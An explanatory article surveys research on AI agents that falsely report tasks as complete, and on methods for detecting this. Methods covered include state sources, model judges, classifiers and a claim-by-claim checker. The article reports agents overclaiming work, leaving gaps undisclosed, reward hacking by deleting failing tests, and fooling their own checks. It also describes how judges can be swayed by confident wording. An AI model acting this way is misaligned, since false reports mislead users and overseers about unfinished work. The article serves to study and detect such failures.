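# Verifying an AI agent's completion claims with records it cannot alter

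## The agent, its report and the records around it

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, whereas a chatbot only replies with text. An agent can open files, run commands, edit code or change settings in a cloud account, and it uses the result of each step to choose the next. Companies use agents to fix bugs, move data between systems, release software and run long computations. When an agent stops, it writes a message to whoever assigned the work. That message usually contains a completion claim, which is a statement that the task, or a named part of it, is done or verified.

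*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the 435 work reports it sampled. An agent can also pass the tests on its work without doing the task they are meant to check. Somebody who trusts the report or the test result in these cases will accept unfinished work. One way to catch this is to compare the claim with a state source, meaning a record of what happened or what is now true, such as a database, the history of a code repository, a usage counter or a bill. But an agent with wide access to a system can sometimes change those records too.

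### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software that runs the agent, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If it produces a tool call, the harness, not the model, runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a final answer, such as Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for". That message ends the turn, and the basic loop has no step that checks whether the file exists.

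The harness also keeps a transcript, the record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once (its context window). When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues from there, which is called compaction. An agent that has worked for many hours may therefore write its final report from a condensed version of its own history.

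An agent's permissions and credentials determine what it can do to a system. A permission is a rule that allows an action, such as writing to one folder or reaching the internet. A credential is a secret, such as a password or an access key, that proves the caller's identity to a service and so determines which permissions apply. Codex confines its shell, the tool that runs commands, to a sandbox that limits which folders it can write to and how it can use the network. The prompt also contains instructions on when to ask the user for approval. But Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. An agent that can write to only one folder on a laptop might still have full access to a company's customer database through an outside tool.

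### An invented example

Suppose a company gives an agent three jobs one evening. The agent must copy 10,000 customer records from an old database table to a new one. It must commit a code fix (save it in the repository's history) and then release it (put the corrected version into service). It must also run a computing job on 8 machines for 6 hours, or 48 machine-hours. The agent has credentials for the database, the repository and the cloud account.

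The next morning the agent reports that everything is finished and all tests pass. In fact 9,400 records arrived in the new table, and the computing job used 11 machine-hours.

A row count would reveal the missing records, and the cloud provider's usage meter would reveal the short job, but neither would show the cause. The copy might have stopped partway or skipped records with badly formatted fields. The job might have crashed on most of the machines. The agent might have misread an error message or never checked for errors. In each case, the company has the same problem and will not learn of it from the report.

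### Why the report became the main account

A developer who watches an agent make one small edit hardly needs a report, but agents now do much longer tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, describes engineering runs that last for days, in which a lead agent coordinates hundreds of subagents (agents that each do part of the work), sometimes more than a thousand. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) shows scientists how to start an agent on a computing cluster, disconnect, and check on it occasionally. It cites a project in which agents built a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, over roughly 2,000 sessions.

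Those sessions have to hand work to one another, but a new session has no memory of the earlier ones, according to an Anthropic post quoted by VentureBeat. The agent usually works around this by leaving itself notes. Anthropic's tutorial recommends a progress file that lists the current status, completed tasks, failed approaches and known limitations. Its *Memory tool* documentation describes a directory of files that the agent can create, read, update and delete between sessions. If the agent in the example writes "customer records copied" in such a file, the next session will probably continue from there and may delete the old table.

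The reader of a report may also be another agent. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, found that developers delegated review to other agents more extensively than any other supervisory work. One developer setup used an "advisor" agent that criticised the work and returned it for correction until it found nothing more to correct. Yang and colleagues point out that subagents return condensed summaries to the agent that coordinates them, with no human reader in between.

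The volume of code is another difficulty. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly commits had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Interviewees in Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu's *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) said they felt distant from code they had not written, which made it harder to review. One interviewee was happy to let the agent "just run wild" on prototypes.

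In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watched their agent's output and intervened when needed. They most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, picked a poor approach or changed more than they had asked for. A developer can notice these problems while the agent is working, but watching it work does not guarantee catching a false statement in its closing message.

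Even an accurate report leaves out a lot. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared final messages with tool calls in 5,851 real coding sessions and found that a message referred to about one action in eleven. That figure alone is not alarming, since a summary doesn't need to list every file the agent opened. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested something closer to what a supervisor needs by asking a language model 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks. The model scored 52.0% when it had only the agent's reports and 92.7% when it had the full record. At the end of the 30 tasks where the agent's repair had passed hidden tests, the gap was still 34.8 percentage points. In one session, the agent had noticed that a password change could, under certain conditions, cause a server error on the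 user's other device instead of a normal logout, but its reports did not convey this.

### Three questions inside "done"

When an agent reports that a task is "done", it may mean that it performed the action, that the system reached the required state, or that this state serves the user's purpose.

An agent can perform a real action without producing the required result. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to update a particular pull request, a proposal to merge code. It merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to an online repository and reported "Done." But the pull request tracked another contributor's copy of the repository, so the push did not update it. In another session, the agent pushed a fix and reported that the production service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it referred to an older commit, and the new version had not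 started. A third agent raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again, but the search page still requested only 100.

A tool call can also take effect while the agent receives an error or a timeout. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) examines this kind of failure. If the agent tries again, it may perform the action twice. If it gives up, it may report a failure when the system is already in the state the user requested, as *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) observes. In the customer-records example, suppose 9,400 customers reach the new table and a retry copies 600 of them a second time. The table then has 10,000 rows, so a simple count would not reveal that it holds only 9,400 of the 10,000 different customers required.

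Purpose is harder to check because it depends on what the user wanted, which they may never have written down. All 10,000 records could arrive without the phone numbers the sales staff need. Anthropic describes an opposite case, in which its model Opus 4.5, while working on a simulated flight-booking problem, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The attempt failed the test as written but gave the customer a better result than the expected answer.

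These questions call for different evidence. The transcript is the natural place to check for an action, and a state source is where to check the resulting state. To establish the purpose, someone has to ask the user, or have the user state it explicitly before the work starts.

### Tests, rewards and wrong verdicts

Most automatic checks on code are tests, short programs that run a piece of software and compare what it does with what it should do. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding problems, gives agents real bug reports and accepts a solution only if the failing tests now pass and no other test breaks. A more general term is verifier, which means the program or person that reads state sources and decides whether a task counts as done. Such checks are also used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a numerical score, called the reward,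 and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anything the check ignores does not affect the score. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two attempts at an audio-delivery task in which a tool rejected the agent's first delivery. One agent acknowledged the failure, and the other claimed to have delivered the files. Both later completed a permitted delivery and received full reward, because the check covered only the final state.

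A verifier can wrongly accept a result or wrongly reject one. The counts in the table come from *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), which compared a verifier's decisions on 229 retail tasks with a separate reference judgment of each result.

| | Check passed | Check failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Task done** | Correct acceptance: 76 | False alarm: 16 |
| **Task not done** | False pass: 54 | Correct rejection: 83 |

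The verifier stopped 61% of the bad results but also rejected 17% of the good ones. The paper reports only 48 false passes because it excludes the other six cases, in which the agent had not said that it was finished.

The table leaves out the agent's own claim, as those six cases show. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term false success for a mismatch between an agent's claim of completion and the actual state of the environment. Cases of false success therefore belong in the bottom row, on either side. In the retail tasks, the agent claimed completion in 131 of the 137 bad results, and the verifier caught 83 of those 131 and missed 48. The bottom row also includes honest failures, in which the agent leaves a task unfinished and admits it.

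Reward hacking, which means satisfying the check while violating the intent of the task, is one cause of false passes. Another is a weak test, which may let through an ordinary mistake that the agent made no effort to hide. An agent can also combine reward hacking with a false report, for instance by deleting a failing test and then reporting that the bug is fixed. In the customer-records example, "all tests pass" might be true if nobody wrote a test that counts the records.

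To place a result in the top or bottom row, somebody has to decide whether the task was done. Researchers grade the agent's claim against a record they call the ground truth, and that record can be wrong. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of scientific computing. A researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that some of its own tasks told agents to reach a certain score while the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions were penalised. For *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a study of how well agents report their progress, researchers had to rebuild the checking environment three times after finding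 defects.

Human judgment has limits too. Yang and colleagues had one author label the claims in each sampled report and another verify the labels, and they left a claim unresolved when they could not settle it from the surviving records. The figure of 10,000 customers may also be wrong. If the old table contained 600 duplicates, 9,400 records would be the right number, and the error would be in the instructions.

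## False success reports: definition and frequency

In the customer-records example, reporting that the copy is complete is a false success, while reporting that 600 records are missing would be an honest failure.

An agent can also misreport its own work. Suppose it claims to have compared all 10,000 new records with the originals, but its transcript shows that it compared only 100. This is an overclaim, a report of work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do, and it would be one even if every record had arrived intact. An undisclosed omission is less blatant. The agent says nothing false about the comparison but doesn't mention that it skipped most of the records, so the reader will probably assume that it checked them all.

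A row count would not expose the overclaim, because the table does not record which rows the agent compared. Someone would have to read the transcript.

Yang and colleagues use a broader term, "unfaithful claim", for any statement that the agent's records contradict or cannot fully support. For example, if an agent tests a plugin against a simulated service and then assures the user that it will start normally in the real program, that assurance goes beyond the evidence even if the plugin does start.

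### Hallucination, lying and intent

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes overclaiming from hallucination, a term people often use for any false statement by a language model. Researchers usually judge a hallucination against the model's input or knowledge of the world, whereas the evidence against an overclaim is the list of the agent's own tool calls, which is already in its context. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* makes a weaker distinction, accepting that false success can be a form of hallucination, but one that arises from the agent's tool results and the state of its environment.

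Lying normally means stating something one believes to be false in order to mislead. Most research on false reports does not try to establish what an agent believed or intended. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without reference to intent. Unlike researchers who study strategic deception, they did not instruct their agents to lie or give them a misdeed to hide.

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had email accounts, file systems and the ability to run commands. In several cases an agent reported completing a task when the state of the system contradicted the report. For example, some agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. When the paper says an agent "believed" it had deleted a secret, the word refers only to what the agent did and reported. The paper gives no rate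 for these false reports because the study was meant to find out which failures were possible.

### A browser agent that logged itself out

The definitions are harder to apply when an agent succeeds and then undoes its work. In one small experiment, a browser agent had to log in to a website. It entered a username and password and clicked Login. The page then showed a Logout link, which the agent correctly took as a sign that the login had worked. The agent then clicked that link. When the Login link reappeared, the agent reported that this link indicated a successful login.

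This is a false success, since the task was to end up logged in and the agent was logged out when it stopped. It is less clear whether this is also an overclaim. The transcript shows that the agent had logged in earlier, and the page did have a Login link, which the agent mistook for a sign of success. But it didn't report the logout, which the user would have wanted to know about. Its recorded reasons don't suggest that it was trying to mislead anyone.

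The verdict depends on the exact task. If the user had only wanted to know whether the password worked, the agent would have answered that at its third step, and the browser's final state would be the wrong thing to check. Anyone grading such a run has to decide beforehand which state must hold and when.

### How often agents misreport test tasks

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* examined 9,876 recorded runs by agents from eight model families on tau2-bench, a simulation of customer-service requests. The benchmark's grading program, which compares the final state with the expected one, had marked 1,730 runs as failures. The study searched the closing message of each failed run for phrases that assert success, such as "successfully", or admit failure, such as "I cannot". It found 616 false successes and 753 honest failures. The remaining 361 messages matched both sets of phrases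 or neither. Phrase matching is crude, but a manual check of 200 runs agreed with 91.5% of its labels.

False successes made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and about 48% in retail tasks, but only 3% (15 of 442) in telecom tasks. The simulated telecom customer could check the state of the system independently, whereas in the other two domains only the agent could change it. The study presents the link between independent checking and a lower share of false successes as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only domain of this kind and its tasks may differ from airline and retail tasks in other ways.

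The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before it acts.

The same study found a higher rate in AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday apps such as email, music and shopping. AppWorld agents write "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finish, so there is no need to interpret their wording. They wrote "success" in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs, or 75.8%. However, the models were old, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and the count excludes two agent designs that wrote "success" every time they finished, as well as runs in which the agent stopped without writing anything.

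OverclaimBench, a test built by Smyth and colleagues, measures how accurately agents describe the extent of their work. Twelve models reviewed collections of files in five scenarios, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except for three scenarios that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused. This left 1,140 runs. The files fitted within every model's context window, and the researchers did not break any tools or withhold any files. They counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results.

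Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs, or 67.9%. In 409 of those runs the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it did not disclose the gap, so 80.4% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. The agent admitted the gap in the remaining 152. A language model classified each report, given a list of the files the agent had and had not read.

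Models misled readers either by falsely claiming a complete review or by not mentioning that the review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 made false claims in 36 of its 100 runs but had no omissions. Grok-4.6 made 8 false claims and 54 omissions. A benchmark that counted only false claims would make Grok look much more reliable than it was.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was partial.

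In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited splitting the work among subagents. Requiring subagents led to more complete reviews. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the final report did not disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

These rates are not a reliable guide to agent work in general. The team designed demanding scenarios, with large collections and evidence spread across several files, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

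*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 45 tasks that the model Kimi K3 failed on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of difficult command-line tasks, when it ran in a harness called openJiuwen. The agent ended 35 of the 45 with a final report, and in all 35 it stated that it had verified every requirement. This agent's claim to have checked everything therefore did not help distinguish its failures from its successes. The review covered one model in one harness, with one counted run per task, so another combination might do better.

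In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found a much lower rate. They asked coding agents to build other agents and compared the builders' final reports with the builders' own records. The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on newly created agents and 3 of 19 on attempts to improve an existing agent. In all nine, the builder claimed completion, and the records contradicted none of the reports in which a builder admitted partial failure.

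This does not mean that most of the builders did good work, since the agents they created averaged 11.2 out of 100 on cases the builders had not seen. In eleven builds, the new agents each scored at least 90 on the practice cases but averaged 9.9 on the unseen ones. A builder that knew only the practice scores could report success without contradicting its own records. The study therefore measures something close to overclaiming, and comparing the reports with the finished product would probably have produced a higher rate.

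Some of the agents that the builders delivered misreported their work too. In 13 of 33 projects to extend an existing agent, the extended agent reported outcomes that its own logs or stored state contradicted. One agent, which was supposed to document the effects of code changes, declared its run complete even though it left four of its five required output categories empty in every test.

### Reports from real coding sessions

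Test tasks are useful because researchers know the right answer, but they may not resemble ordinary work. Yang and colleagues drew their 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents in public code repositories, taking at most one report from each session. Of these reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more. The researchers caution that this percentage describes their sample and does not estimate the rate for the whole collection. The developers had all chosen to log their sessions, and the data included no private company code.

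To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, the team studied a separate set of cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent then admitted the problem. They sorted 339 claims into four categories. The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit more than one category.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported that its fix ensured that certain database tables existed, but its code discarded every command that would have created them. |
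| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending to-do items when the folder contained 10. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a lack of sound without ruling out the others. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was in a pull request that had merged before the fix existed. |

The most common overstatement of success was claiming that a task was complete when a required part was missing. In one session, an agent had to replace text boxes on a web page with dropdown menus. It changed one form, confirmed that the program still built, and reported that all the changes were in place, but other controls on the same page still used text boxes. Agents also promised behaviour that failed under certain conditions, or treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole feature worked. The edits and checks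 were often real, so a reader who found the changed code might well have believed the rest of the report.

Resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, because a few cases took very long. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9% in a sample from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction may have been with the broken software rather than the report about it. The team could only study problems that a user had noticed, so the effects of unnoticed ones are unknown.

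*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a far lower figure for the same collection. Zhang and a team at Transluce, an AI research organisation, used a language model to check each session against detailed rules for "overselling", which includes declaring unfinished tasks done, overstating certainty and concealing errors. They found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and in 0.1% of 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions. For example, one agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert.

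### Why the rates range from 2% to 80%

Zhang used the same source of conversations as Yang and colleagues, and most of the gap between 37% and 1.8% probably comes from their different thresholds. Yang and colleagues counted any report with at least one false or unsupported claim, which could be as minor as a wrong number of to-do items. Zhang counted a session as severe only if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had significant consequences, such as sending unreviewed code directly into service. Zhang's team also designed their rules to avoid false accusations in severe cases. Many of the reports that Yang and colleagues marked as unfaithful would presumably not have counted as severe.

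The denominator can matter just as much. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that controlled robot arms and compared their completion claims with the physical results. When Claude Opus 5.5 failed a task, it claimed success 82.1% of the time. But it succeeded at most tasks, so only 26.0% of its completion claims were false. Someone who is told a task is done needs the 26.0% figure, because they don't yet know whether the task failed. The 82.1% figure is useful for judging how likely the agent is to admit a failure.

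The table shows how the rates change with the denominator. Some of the figures follow from multiplying or dividing the published ones.

| Source | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, customer service | False success | 1,730 failed runs | 36% |
| | | All 9,876 runs | 6% |
| Smyth and colleagues | False claim of a full review, or an undisclosed gap | 774 incomplete runs | 80% |
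| | | All 1,140 runs | 55% |
| Bai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 | False claim of completion | Failed runs | 82% |
| | | Completion claims | 26% |
| | | All runs | 25% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | 435 reports | 37% |
| Zhang | Severe overselling | 4,788 public sessions | 1.8% |

The tasks also differ. OverclaimBench requires tedious reading that an agent can skip without any visible error, while a developer in a real session may notice a problem and correct the agent before it finishes. These rates are not interchangeable, so a company deciding how far to trust its agent would have to measure the rate of false reports on its own tasks.

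### Evidence from newer models

Newer models still make false success reports. Bai and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on robot tasks. GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 70.9% of the tasks it failed, and 21.8% of its completion claims were false. However, robot control is an unusual job for these models, and they may report more accurately on code.

There is some evidence of progress in reducing false success reports. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst firm's summary of the model's safety documentation, describes a simulation by OpenAI that covered more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra fabricated completed work much less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and triggered about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour overall.

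### Why agents report success they have not achieved

One explanation for false success reports is that training rewards the appearance of success. If a grader sees a convincing final report but cannot see whether the agent did the work, a report that admits a gap may score lower than one that claims completion, so training would discourage honesty. Smyth and colleagues also suggest a version of this explanation in which the grader makes no mistakes. If the training tasks were easy enough that agents always did the work they reported, training would never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only later, on longer or more tedious jobs.

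Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that only looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite a related case in which a model trained to predict the results of tool calls learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. Its scores from a model judge rose, but its predictions became no more accurate.

Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training caused the overclaiming they measured, and some evidence fits poorly with the theory that it did. OpenAI tried to correct o3's behaviour by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Perhaps the training did not generalize from impossible tasks to tedious ones. The theory also suggests that false reports should become more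 common as tasks get harder, because completing them takes more work while claiming completion still takes little. In AppWorld, however, false successes fell from 88.2% of failures on the easiest tasks to 70.1% on the hardest.

Another explanation is that agents check their work badly. The evidence for this is more direct because researchers can see the checks in the transcripts. Li and colleagues point out that the agents in their study never saw the grader's criteria and had to invent their own tests. In one task, Kimi K3 had to design a simulated game console whose picture matched a reference exactly. It made some real repairs, but eliminated the remaining mismatch in its test only by comparing two different frames of video. It then reported a perfect match, while the grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. The harness had prompted the agent to check its work again before finishing,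 but the agent repeated the same faulty comparison, so a reminder to check is unlikely to help an agent that has chosen the wrong test.

In a follow-up analysis of 23 robot tasks, Bai and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra made 92.1% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, compared with 69.7% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Agents also misread evidence they have, as the browser agent did with the Login link. In three of the 35 reports Li and colleagues reviewed, the agent had noticed a discrepancy but blamed it on something outside its work, such as a fault in its test. The grader later failed the work on those points. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* describes a similar habit in Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which tended in its written reasoning to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Obvious failures may be easier to report correctly.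 In the browser experiment, another model reported honestly in 18 of 20 runs when the experimenter cut off its session and the login page came back.

Poor checking and misread evidence can account for many false successes, but they are weaker explanations for overclaims. An agent can tell from its own tool calls that it has not opened a file, without running a test. Training seems a more plausible cause of overclaims. It might also cause some of the poor checking, since an agent that earns the same reward with or without a careful check has little reason to learn to make one. Nobody has separated these causes by changing the reward and measuring the reports that follow. The robot study suggests that missing information is often not the obstacle. When Bai and colleagues showed the last camera images from GPT-6 Astra's false claims to a fresh copy of the same model, it recognised the failure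 in 80.9% of them.

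## Checking a report by having a model read the transcript

One way to check a report is to give the transcript to a second language model, called a model judge, and ask it whether the agent did the work. The harness already keeps the transcript, so the judge doesn't need access to the customer database or the cloud account, and nobody has to write a new check for each task.

Running a judge also takes little time and computation. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared judges for agents that operate phone apps. The method that used the fewest tokens (words or parts of words) needed between 1,600 and 4,200 per run and typically took 4 to 13 seconds, depending on the model. Other methods reached 86% to 91% accuracy in three trials on tasks that were not used to choose the judge.

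A judge can also check claims that leave no trace in the final state, such as how many customer records an agent compared. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this on a simulated support desk, where the agent had to confirm that a customer was eligible before paying a refund. Mohammadi took correct runs and planted one mistake in each, such as skipping the eligibility check, without changing the final reply. A small model told to check every step flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones. A small model can therefore notice a missing step, though an agent's own mistakes are probably less clear-cut than planted ones.

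### What the judge has to read

Giving the judge only the agent's report would take even less compute, but it works badly. When Mohammadi showed the same small model only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of mistake. It flagged the correct versions of those runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

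Xu and colleagues found that a model answered 52.0% of questions correctly from agents' reports and 92.7% from full records, which gives some idea of how much a judge would miss without the full record. Giving the model everything that had appeared in the terminal raised its score only to 73.6%. The agents themselves answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, so they could supply most of the missing facts on request.

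Two annotators examined a sample and estimated that 55% and 59% of the gap came from facts the reports mentioned without enough detail. One report referred to a test with a fake database program but left out that the agent had written two test scripts with different purposes. Adding a bare mention of a fact to a report made no measurable difference to scores, while adding the supporting evidence raised them by about 19 points, although the researchers chose that evidence with the answers in view. When a model with the full record rewrote the reports at about the same length, scores rose by about eight points, so better writing would close only part of the gap.

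### Judges of customer-service conversations

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested whether judges that read whole conversations could tell false successes from genuine ones. It used about 95 false successes and 105 genuine successes from the customer-service tasks, with five models as judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judge answered "completed" or "not completed" and gave a confidence from 0 to 1. The study converted each answer into a suspicion score, so "not completed" with confidence 0.9 scored 0.9, and "completed" with the same confidence scored 0.1.

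The study measured the judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of false successes a judge catches against the share of genuine successes it wrongly flags, as the threshold for raising an alarm moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen false success has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine success, with ties counting as half.

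Suppose a judge gives two false successes scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two genuine successes scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The false success has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect judge would have an AUROC of 1, and random guessing would give 0.5 on average.

The study used five prompts. One presented the full conversation, one removed the agent's closing message, and one removed everything the agent had written, leaving the user's requests and the tool results. The fourth had the judge work through a checklist, the fifth had it go turn by turn, and neither produced a score above 0.59. In another test, three of the judges also received the official task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken.

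| Judge | Full conversation | No closing message | No agent text | Full conversation plus specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | not tested |

No combination exceeded 0.65, but a much simpler program reached 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. It counted words and two-word phrases, gave more weight to those that were rare in other conversations, and learned from labelled examples which ones tended to accompany false success. It took about a millisecond per conversation, while a judge took roughly four seconds.

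*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* also reports that when each method flagged its 10% most suspicious conversations, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. This comparison is misleading because the published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the conversations in the classifier's test but about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge could find at most 22% of the false successes by flagging 10% of the conversations. AUROC does not depend on this proportion, so the problem does not affect the gap between 0.64 and 0.83.

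At that 10% setting, half of the classifier's alarms were false. When the researcher trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. One version recovered to 0.83 after training on 100 examples of each kind from the new domain. A company would therefore need its own labelled examples, and to label them it would need to know what really happened in its systems.

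### Does confident language mislead judges?

According to the study, the scores are low because judges give credit for confident closing language. Three of the judges rated the likelihood of failure on a scale from 0 to 1, and their ratings were 0.27 to 0.36 lower for conversations with phrases such as "successfully" than for conversations that admitted failure, whatever the real outcome. When a model rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, two judges each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases.

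Confident language cannot be the whole explanation, because the best score was still only 0.605 with all of the agent's text removed. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested the idea on code by showing three judges the same patches with and without the agent's final message. The message changed the rate at which they accepted failed patches by less than 1.5 percentage points in either direction, and none of the changes was distinguishable from chance. A patch gives the judge something concrete to inspect, which may make the final message matter less than it does in a conversation.

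The classifier's result could also have been circular. The study had identified false successes by phrases in the closing message, so a classifier trained on closing messages might just relearn those phrases. To check, the researcher hid the 30 most telling phrases, and the AUROC fell only from 0.940 to 0.939. (These scores are higher than 0.83 because the same tasks could appear in both training and testing.) Training on everything except the closing message gave 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone, so the useful signal was evidently spread through the whole conversation.

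A third control used AppWorld, where the label came from the agent's status field and the classifier saw only the names of the agent's calls to each app. The classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54. This rules out an overlap between labels and text, but it is weak evidence against judges. All 200 runs that the judges read had failed, half with a claim of success and half with an admission of failure. The prompt asked whether the agent had completed its task, so the right answer was always no, and a judge that answered no every time with equal confidence would have scored 0.5. The classifier learned to separate false claims of success from honest failures, a distinction the agent's status field already records.

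### Checking one claim at a time

A judge that looks for mistakes in the work can overlook mistakes in the report. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to otherwise correct replies. The small model that had caught every skipped step flagged one of the promises every time, but it flagged the other three in only one of 42 cases.

FaithDetector, a program by Yang and colleagues, starts from the report instead. It runs on GPT-6 Astra and receives the full report and the transcript up to that point, but nothing later, such as a user's complaint. It picks out the statements that the records could confirm or contradict. For each one, it searches the transcript for evidence, labels the claim faithful or unfaithful, and returns its reasons and the passage it relied on.

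FaithDetector guides its search with the categories of unfaithful claim that the team had found in real reports. If a report claims that a feature is complete, FaithDetector checks which required parts the agent delivered. If the report cites a test result, it checks whether the test ran on the same version of the code. One agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", but the saved code loaded more entries only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector caught the difference, but a plain prompt to the same model did not.

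That plain prompt asked GPT-6 Astra whether it could find any unfaithful claims in the report, and the model could search the same transcript. The comparison covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. Of the claims FaithDetector flagged, 90.9% were unfaithful (its precision), and it caught 87.0% of all the unfaithful claims (its recall). The plain prompt had 78.8% precision and 59.7% recall.

The main metric is macro-F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), and is high only when both are high. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for unfaithful claims with the F1 for faithful ones, so that the more common faithful claims do not dominate the score. FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the plain prompt scored 80.42%.

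Some of FaithDetector's false alarms came from too strict a standard of evidence. One agent successfully ran a standard installation command and reported that the command had created a particular file. The command normally creates that file, so the annotators accepted the claim. FaithDetector rejected it because the agent had not looked at the file afterwards, though a stricter company might prefer that verdict.

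### Why the results differ

A macro-F1 of 93% and an AUROC of 0.64 can't be compared directly, but the difference in performance is too large for the choice of metric to explain. One possible explanation is that GPT-6 Astra is a newer model. It did fairly well even with the plain prompt, and the judges in the customer-service study were all considerably older.

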